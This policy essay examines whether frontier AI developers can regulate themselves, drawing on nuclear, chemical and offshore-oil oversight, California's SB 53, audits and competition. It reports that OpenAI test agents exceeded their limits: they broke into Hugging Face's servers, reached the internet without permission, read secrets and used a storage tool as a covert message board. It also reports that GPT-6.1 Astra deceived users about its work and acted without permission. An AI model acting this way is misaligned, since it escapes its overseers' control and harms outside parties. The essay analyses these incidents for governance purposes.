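Gray Swan's tracker seems closer to the register in the way that matters most for self-regulation, because outsiders can use it to rank companies on the same scale and embarrass the worst. Perplexity is more like a plant's total output, which helps in judging how much could go wrong but reveals little about how carefully the plant is run. However, the tracker measures cheating, which is a tendency rather than a dangerous capability. A model that never cheats might still be able to help a novice make a pathogen, and a low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tasks does not rule out cheating on others.

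### Secrecy and deeper kinds of opacity

Publishing more data would settle some of these disputes but not all of them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost distinguishes six reasons why overseers cannot see what they need to:

| Kind of opacity | Source | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps information secret | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much for the overseer to review | Partly |
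| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn broad legal principles into technical rules | Partly |
| Epistemic | No reliable way to verify the thing exists | No |
| Adversarial | The system behaves differently under test | No |
| Self-referential | The company sets, runs and interprets its own tests | No |

The sceptic who could not test Mythos Preview was complaining about proprietary opacity. Access would have solved that problem but left an epistemic one, because it would not have shown whether success on an undefended network predicts success on a defended one.

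METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had seen that evidence, but much of it still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

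Rost offers the typology as a hypothesis, based on one person's reading of six cases. Those cases cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. The "no" for self-referential opacity also seems too pessimistic if it means nothing can be done. Disclosure alone may not help when a company assesses its own work, but a government can appoint someone else to assess it. Epistemic opacity is harder to fix, because a new assessor would lack the same science.

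### Acting on crude measurements

One counterargument is that people can act on imperfect measurements and have done so before. Campaigners pressured polluters with emissions figures that were often rough estimates, and nuclear regulators relied partly on counts of emergency shutdowns. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, takes this view, treating the tests of Mythos as sufficient reason for policymakers to act urgently.

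The reply is convincing for high scores. Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months is wide, but a government can help hospitals fix their software faster without knowing whether Mythos Preview was five or ten months ahead of the trend. An overseer can also restrict a model without fully understanding it, as Rost notes in discussing a regulator's power to order a shutdown.

A developer that leaves off a safeguard because its model failed a test is assuming that the model lacks the capability, which the test cannot establish. If skilled testers with generous budgets repeatedly failed to elicit the capability, the developer could reasonably rely on that result, but it would need to explain why an attacker could not do better.

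The comparison with early chemical data is also limited because AI tests become less useful as models improve. A pound of arsenic is the same now as it was in 1988, so researchers could improve their estimates and toxicity weights while measuring the same thing. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% five years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and companies have largely stopped reporting the results, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Testers therefore have to keep building harder tests and establishing how well each new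 test's scores predict harm.

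## What AI developers know and outsiders do not

A developer knows how its model scored on the company's own tests and whether the model misbehaved during them. Outsiders find out only if the developer tells them or somebody forces it to, so harder tests do not help them if they never see the results. Nobody, including the developer, yet knows whether a model that can take over an undefended network could also take over a defended one, and only more research will settle that.

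An incident in July 2026 shows how much more a developer can know than the public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model was responsible. The following week OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The attack resulted from a test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards.

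OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that the agents being tested had turned a software storage tool into a message board, which they used to move through the network. Around the end of May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and others reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the same activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the test. The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

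Developers hold at least five kinds of information that outsiders lack, and OpenAI's summer provides an example of each:

| Kind of information | What OpenAI knew | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models in internal use | An internal research model did most to drive the attack | OpenAI's statements in July and August |
| Near misses | Agents had got onto the internet without permission weeks earlier | OpenAI's technical report |
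| How safeguards perform | The monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff let the test continue | OpenAI's technical report |
| Security breaches | Agents read 956 secrets, including login credentials, on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's technical report |
| Full test results | How a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did on tests of its honesty | A summary in an interview in September |

OpenAI supplied everything in the right-hand column. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but still did not know whose model was responsible.

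In June, one team at OpenAI had seen part of the danger, so saying that the company "knew" about it is also a simplification. Other staff looked at a later alert and judged it tolerable. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Under a disclosure rule, outsiders can learn only what someone inside the company has recognised as worth reporting.

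The message board was what the nuclear industry calls a precursor, the kind of event that INPO's members have to share with one another. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. An early warning from OpenAI might have led other developers to check their test environments, much as a warning about Davis-Besse might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island.

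### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026) first reported this in The Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but researchers raised concerns about it during internal testing.

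Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its instructions by continuing without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

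The public had received one earlier warning about the Astra line. On 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. That warning may have concerned an earlier version than the one OpenAI shelved. It also covered the model's capabilities rather than the behavior on which OpenAI based its September decision.

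The public learned that the model had failed, and roughly why. To check the decision, an outsider would need the scores, the standard they fell short of, and some records of the deception. Jain also compared the model with OpenAI's previous one, but that does not show whether a competitor was already selling something worse.

A chemical plant's yearly record differs in almost every respect:

| | Chemical plant | GPT-6.1 Astra |
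|---|---|---|
| Who decided that the public should know | Congress | OpenAI |
| What the public gets | Pounds of each listed chemical | A description of two problems |
| What outsiders can compare it with | Other plants, and the same plant in other years | OpenAI's previous model, in OpenAI's words |
| When it appears | July of the following year | Shortly before the planned launch |

Chemical releases are disclosed much more slowly. If a plant releases arsenic in January, the figure becomes public about 18 months later, whereas people heard about Astra before they could have used it. The chemical figures are also often rough estimates. But a plant has to file every year, even when the numbers are embarrassing, while OpenAI could have dropped Astra without telling the public.

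The shelving is evidence in favour of self-regulation, since OpenAI gave up an imminent launch because of its own tests. It is hard to know how far to generalise from it. Zeff calls it rare, but outsiders can count only the cancellations they hear about, and companies are more likely to publicise a cautious decision than a narrow pass. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the decision followed a summer of alarming incidents and came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have done the same in a quieter year.

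### Frameworks and system cards

The oldest remedy is for companies to publish their plans and test results. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires this of large frontier developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says their published plan, or framework, must cover internal governance, incident response and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), among other things. Developers must review the framework every year and, before releasing a new or modified frontier model, publish a report on its capabilities, intended uses and assessed catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

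Anyone can read these documents, but developers have to report on a model only when they release it. A shelved model never needs a report. Neither did the internal model that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI said "was never intended for public release", quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. They do this every three months by default, but the public cannot see the summaries.

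California's SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks but provides no systematic way to verify that they comply, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. It is also not always clear which promises the law covers. OpenAI has its long-standing Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a *Frontier Governance Framework* written for the California and EU rules. The newer document says that the two may define catastrophic risk differently and that the older one sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. A company could presumably break one of those additional promises without breaking the law.

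OpenAI proposed going further on the day it shelved Astra. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The eventual aim is to write safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, though OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Developers would produce these documents even for models they never released, which would be a clear improvement if someone outside the company read them.

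### Incident reports

SB 53 gives a frontier developer fifteen days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
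- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* says the reporting duty covers only physical harm, which is nearly right, and that an earlier bill would have required companies to report all incidents.

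The attack on Hugging Face was the obvious test of this rule. A lawyer for the advocacy group Encode told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that it was the first very big example of an AI breaking out of its test environment in a way nobody intended. Yet California said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Officials in other states used ordinary investigative powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI, which had originally opposed the California law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

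The reporting threshold is far too high for learning from near misses. If American nuclear operators had to report only accidents that hurt people, the regulator would see almost none of the precursors it now studies. A low threshold produces many dull reports, but a small team of analysts can discard those quickly.

The penalty is also small. ITPro reports that legislators cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Under the earlier deterrence formula, a $1 million fine would deter only neglect that saves a company less than $450,000 a year, even with the clearest signal (a gap of 0.45 between p1 and p0). Delaying a major model surely costs more than that.

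SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and does not require the state to publish an anonymised summary until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports California has received. The state might also stop receiving them, because the statute, as reproduced in the legal database CounselStack, lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule does not require reports to be sent to California.

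The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement powers following a year later. A company that signs the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. New York allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

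An attack like the one on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt. But it was driven mainly by an unreleased model, and the European rules are least settled for such models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis which concludes that the AI Act covers systems companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out how those duties operate in practice. Reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the code does not require the office to publish them. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared.

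### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a company has decided not to report. California law already protected workers who report illegal acts, but much reckless behaviour in AI is legal. SB 53 therefore also protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel.

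The main weakness of California's whistleblower protections is eligibility, which late amendments narrowed, as *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) explains. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who tested Astra would probably qualify, but an engineer on another team who noticed agents swapping messages might not. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, though not in New York's law or the Seoul commitments.

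Reports from employees stay confidential, so there is no public count of these either. Even if they were public, whistleblowing would be a poor way to monitor companies. It depends on one person noticing a problem and risking a career to report it, and it produces isolated accounts that outsiders cannot use to rank companies. It is useful as a threat, because a company that hides a bad result has to trust everyone who saw it to keep quiet. In Astra's case, researchers complained internally and OpenAI acted, so nobody had to go outside the company.

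### Independent audits

An auditor with access to confidential records could tell outsiders whether to believe the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits in detail. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

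Auditors would need access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, among other things. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Because AI systems change quickly, auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse once those conditions no longer applied.

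Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access and make them less reliant on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, so for now an audit mainly protects against carelessness and exaggeration.

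SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. The EU code calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Most assessment therefore happens under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Even METR's unusually deep study of Anthropic was published with most of the key evidence redacted.

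There are two further reasons for caution. First, several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits, although that does not make them wrong. Second, compulsory outside certification had no measurable effect on accidents at plants in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Brundage and colleagues recognise that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They suggest an official body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies, and look for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

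### How well companies have documented their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tested what outsiders could confirm without special access. Sixteen companies had signed eight commitments to the White House, most of them in 2023. The researchers broke these down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised.

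| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (highest) | 83% |
| Average of all sixteen | 54% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13% |
| Average for securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the sixteen signatories scored zero on securing model weights. The scores measure documentation rather than conduct, so a company may guard its weights well but score zero because it has good reasons not to disclose how. Some signatories mostly do not build models, and Apple had much less time than the others because it signed only in July 2024. The scores predate SB 53, and companies may have published more since.

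The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. Forum members seem to do better than their peers, whereas Responsible Care attracted companies that were dirtier than theirs. But the Forum's members are also large companies that build the leading models and publish a lot about them, so the Forum may have done little to raise their scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that commitments should be specific enough to check and that companies should report how they have met them. The White House had not set up a mechanism for either.

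### Reasons to keep some of it secret

Full disclosure would be a mistake. OpenAI's agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a storage tool that other companies use, and publishing the details before anyone had fixed it would have helped criminals. Publishing the exact requests that get past a model's safeguards would help them too. Publishing test questions can ruin the test, because developers can train their models on the answers. Companies also have a legitimate interest in protecting their training methods from competitors, and disclosing how they store their models' weights could help thieves steal them.

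Disclosure can also make people less frank. If every internal worry about a model might end up in a newspaper, managers may discourage staff from writing worries down. INPO keeps its grades private for a similar reason.

These arguments justify less secrecy than companies might like. Most apply to technical detail, and many no longer apply once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI could say how many times its agents have left their test environment this year without revealing how to repeat it. Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose more about their conduct without harming their finances, reputation or security. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

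The nuclear industry's compromise is to share INPO's assessments with visiting peers and the industry's insurer but not with the public, while the NRC publishes operators' reports of events and faults. Outsiders can therefore read about a broken diesel generator at a named plant, but not what INPO thought of the plant's management.

AI developers publish their judgement that a model is safe enough to release, but near misses mostly stay private unless the company volunteers them. If they copied the nuclear arrangement, they would instead publish incidents, with the dangerous details removed, and keep frank assessments confidential. Competing AI developers are less suited than nuclear utilities to reading one another's assessments because they have trade secrets to protect, so an independent auditor or an insurer would have to do much of what peers do in the nuclear industry.

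## Number of companies, competition and the threat of regulation

Nuclear operators can read one another's assessments partly because there are few of them and they hardly compete. AI developers are also few, which should make self-regulation easier, but their fierce competition should make it harder.

### A dozen companies instead of 180

In 1965 the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Each member of a large group bears the full burden of their own contribution but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each prefers to let the others contribute. Small groups do better because each member's share of the benefit is larger.

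An industry's reputation is a shared interest of this kind. Suppose a precaution costs one company $10 million and, by making a disaster less likely, is worth $300 million to the whole industry. If the companies are all the same size, each one's share depends only on how many there are:

| | Companies | Each one's share | Worth paying $10 million alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical association, 1990s | About 180 | $1.7 million | No |
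| US nuclear utilities, 2010 | 26 | $11.5 million | Barely |
| Frontier AI developers | About 12 | $25 million | Yes |

Thomas (2026) proposes an industry regulator for AI in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* and expects it to have "perhaps a dozen" members. Thomas also notes that every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Most chemical companies did not join Responsible Care, though the largest ones did.

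In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray model groups that lobby against each other and find that larger groups are more effective if the burden of contributing rises steeply enough, for example if doubling a contribution quadruples its burden. Ten people who each give one hour then bear a total burden of 10, while one person who gives ten hours bears a burden of 100.

That reasoning applies better to lobbying than to safety. Companies can combine their lobbying, but several careful companies cannot make up for one that causes a disaster. If each company independently has a 5% chance of being dangerously careless, the chance that at least one is careless is 46% with 12 companies, 74% with 26 and almost 100% with 180. A dozen companies are also easier to watch than thousands. Thomas points out that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of American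 brokerage firms. However, each AI developer has far more political influence than a typical broker.

On numbers alone, then, AI looks much better placed than the chemical industry and at least as well placed as nuclear power.

### Racing for customers, capital and staff

In INPO's early years, most American nuclear utilities were regulated monopolies. State regulators set their prices to cover approved costs. A utility that shut down a reactor for repairs had to pay for replacement power, but its customers could not switch to another supplier. Some states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, when INPO was already well established.

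Thomas explains that an AI developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for its next model's computing power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the race for market share as "existential" and predicts that it will distort how companies divide their research spending.

Competition changes the earlier sums. Suppose that a company taking the $10 million precaution alone also loses $40 million of sales to its rivals, and that the precaution is worth $25 million to each of the twelve companies:

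- A company that takes the precaution alone ends up $25 million worse off (25 − 10 − 40).
- If all twelve take it, nobody loses sales and each gains $290 million (12 × 25 − 10).
- If eleven take it and the twelfth picks up $40 million of extra sales by skipping it, the twelfth gains $315 million (11 × 25 + 40).

Each company therefore wants the others to follow the rule but would prefer not to follow it itself. A small group can sometimes maintain such a rule without an outside enforcer, because members can retaliate against one that cheats, but they have to notice the cheating quickly.

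### Anthropic's changed commitments

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Second, American politics had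 shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described the highest of its security levels for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts more weight on competition, attributing the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic loosened its commitment in anticipation.

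In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers of models that could dramatically speed up AI research make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to take steps towards that standard, such as ambitious security research and better monitoring of its own staff and models, but does not guarantee that it will meet it.

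An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
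| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a company would lose the most by keeping a promise to delay. Such a race may also be the usual state of the industry. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

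The commitments also require Anthropic to know how careful its competitors are. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Nuclear operators can learn how careful other operators are from INPO's peer inspections, but AI developers have no equivalent.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic abandoned promises, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Thomas is more forgiving, arguing that competition left the company no choice. That seems too strong, because Anthropic also blamed poor measurement and politics, and has since shown that it had some room to slow down.

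Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

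The six-week delay is about half of a three-month lead, and Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading. One company can therefore exercise some restraint in a close race. It is much less clear that it could pause for a year, which the old policy might have required.

Competition can also reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies attract talented staff through responsible practices that competitors then copy. Amodei asks recruits who join because of one of these practices to tell the companies they turned down. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

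This mechanism is plausible because AI researchers understand safety practices better than most customers. But Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff if even the best company's practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic.

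### When one company's accident hurts the rest

Competitors may still cooperate if they expect to share the blame for an accident. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this in the American chemical industry. They studied 735 companies and 92 accidents that injured or killed people between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme.

The study used each company's previous 254 days of trading to estimate how its share price normally moved with the market. It then compared the company's actual return over the five days after another company's accident with its expected return. For example, if the market's movement implied a rise of 0.5% and the shares fell by 0.6%, the abnormal return was −1.1%.

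| Period | Average loss after another company's accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | About 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | Negligible |

In the middle period, a company worth $10 billion could expect to lose about $110 million because of an accident at another company's plant, if it had operations in the same part of the industry. The estimate for the first period is the least certain, because only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal. Barnett and King checked whether investors had simply become less worried as time passed after Bhopal, and found no evidence for this.

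After 1989, an accident did less damage to other companies if it happened at a member of Responsible Care. Those companies benefited whether or not they belonged to the programme. Barnett and King suggest that the benefit came from better communication, such as plant tours before an accident and prompt information afterwards, though they did not measure communication directly.

This result weakens the case for relying on shared reputation to make companies safer, because an industry that can protect its reputation through public relations has less need to improve its conduct. Investors may have been partly right to stay calm, since Responsible Care probably did prevent some accidents, but King and Lenox found no matching improvement in emissions.

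Barnett and King also cite earlier research that found that electric utilities as a group lost market value after Three Mile Island. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a comparable AI accident would damage the reputation of the whole AI industry. It treats this as a collective action problem because a developer that takes a risk bears only part of any resulting damage. It also expects overconfidence to be common in such a young industry. A founder who is sure that the accident will happen at another company has little reason to pay for precautions, but may have a strong reason to want rules for other developers.

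Shared reputation motivates companies only if the public notices the harm and blames the industry for it. Barnett and King found that accidents without injuries did not affect even the responsible company's share price. People generally know whose chemical plant exploded, but the victim of malicious software may never learn that a criminal used an AI model to help write it. After the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. That was enough information to harm the industry's reputation, but nobody could punish OpenAI until it came forward.

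Barnett and King quote research suggesting that a small accident can cause great alarm if people see the technology as unfamiliar and poorly understood. AI fits that description. A small but dramatic failure might therefore frighten developers into cooperating, while larger harms that nobody traces to AI would not.

### The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO

Offshore drilling is an earlier test of whether a competitive industry can copy INPO. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed eleven workers in 2010, recommended that oil companies create a safety institute of their own. The commission recognised that oil companies were more varied than nuclear utilities and might not want competitors to see their proprietary technology. It also insisted that the institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group.

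In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The centre shares good practice, collects safety data from its members and accredits outside auditors, but it has no equivalent of INPO's graded inspections. The oil companies thus adopted the parts of INPO's model that reveal least to competitors.

After the spill, the federal government also required offshore operators to run safety management systems and have them audited, so it is hard to say how much the Center for Offshore Safety itself contributed. AI developers have the advantage of being fewer than oil companies, but they have the same reasons for secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum is currently more like the Center for Offshore Safety than INPO.

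### Washington's interventions in 2026

For AI, the nearest equivalent to the nuclear regulator's power to shut down a plant is the American government's power to hold back a model. Within five weeks in 2026, the government restricted or delayed models from Anthropic and then OpenAI because of fears about hacking, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis published that October. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

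These interventions show that the government can quickly impose a penalty that matters to a developer. But they do little to enforce the industry's own promises, because the government was reacting to what the models could do. A penalty gives companies no reason to be careful if it falls equally on careful and careless ones. The government intervened against Anthropic even though the company had already voluntarily restricted access to Mythos Preview.

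In September, Anthropic gave independent evaluators permanent access to the company, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. If evaluators inside every leading company could share what they learned, they could supply some of the knowledge that Anthropic's conditional commitments depend on.

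### A supervised industry regulator

Thomas wants Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum into something like FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve major rule changes. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the commission has 60 days to reverse them.

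Under Thomas's plan, every company above certain thresholds for measures such as computing power or revenue would have to join. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new federal agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. A developer that ignored this requirement could be fined or have its model suspended.

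Compulsory membership would solve much of the competition problem within the United States, because a careful company would no longer lose sales to an American rival that skipped the same precaution. Foreign developers, however, could remain outside the system. A dozen powerful members might also dominate their regulator, so Thomas recommends strong independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene.

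The plan does less to address the difficulty of measurement. Thomas's example assumes a biological test with a clear threshold, but Anthropic abandoned its old approach partly because its models had reached a level at which the tests gave no clear answer. A regulator could still require extra safeguards whenever the results were ambiguous, but it would need the authority to insist on them while a company was losing money and arguing that its model was safe.

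The heads of three leading laboratories have also called for regulation. The Next Web reports that all three want independent testing before release and a single body that can restrict the most dangerous models, but they disagree about how it should work:

| | Model for the new body | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The federal aviation regulator | A government agency could block a release |
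| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA | The industry would pay, the government would oversee it, and reviews would start as voluntary |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum would use access to models and markets as leverage |

It makes sense for companies in a race to ask for a rule that binds their rivals too. They may also benefit in a less admirable way, if the rule keeps smaller competitors out. Critics in The Next Web feared that startups, unlike the largest developers, could not afford the lawyers and security teams that certification requires. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance would add little to the barrier to entry.

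OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make government testing compulsory for the most capable models, but it weakens this requirement by giving the testers no power to block a release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so the plan relies mainly on public embarrassment to restrain developers.

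### Antitrust law

Antitrust law already limits how trade associations can punish their members, and it may also prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down. Having only a few AI companies makes cooperation easier, but it could also make an agreement to delay their models look more like a cartel restricting supply.

In its blueprint, OpenAI asks the government for legal certainty that developers may share information about threats, test methods and incidents. That would help developers learn from one another's mistakes, but they would probably need stronger legal protection to punish a member or agree on a common delay. Thomas argues that a law creating a supervised regulator would provide that protection, as the law does for FINRA.

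### A mutual insurer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends compulsory mutual insurance, which would give developers a financial stake in one another's safety. The scheme would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. It would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would still be paying for its own losses. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company but received no funding from it for this research.

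If twelve equal members shared a $20 billion loss, each would pay about $1.7 billion. That would give them a strong reason to inspect one another, even if the public blamed only the company that caused the disaster. The reason would be weaker for losses larger than the insurer could pay.

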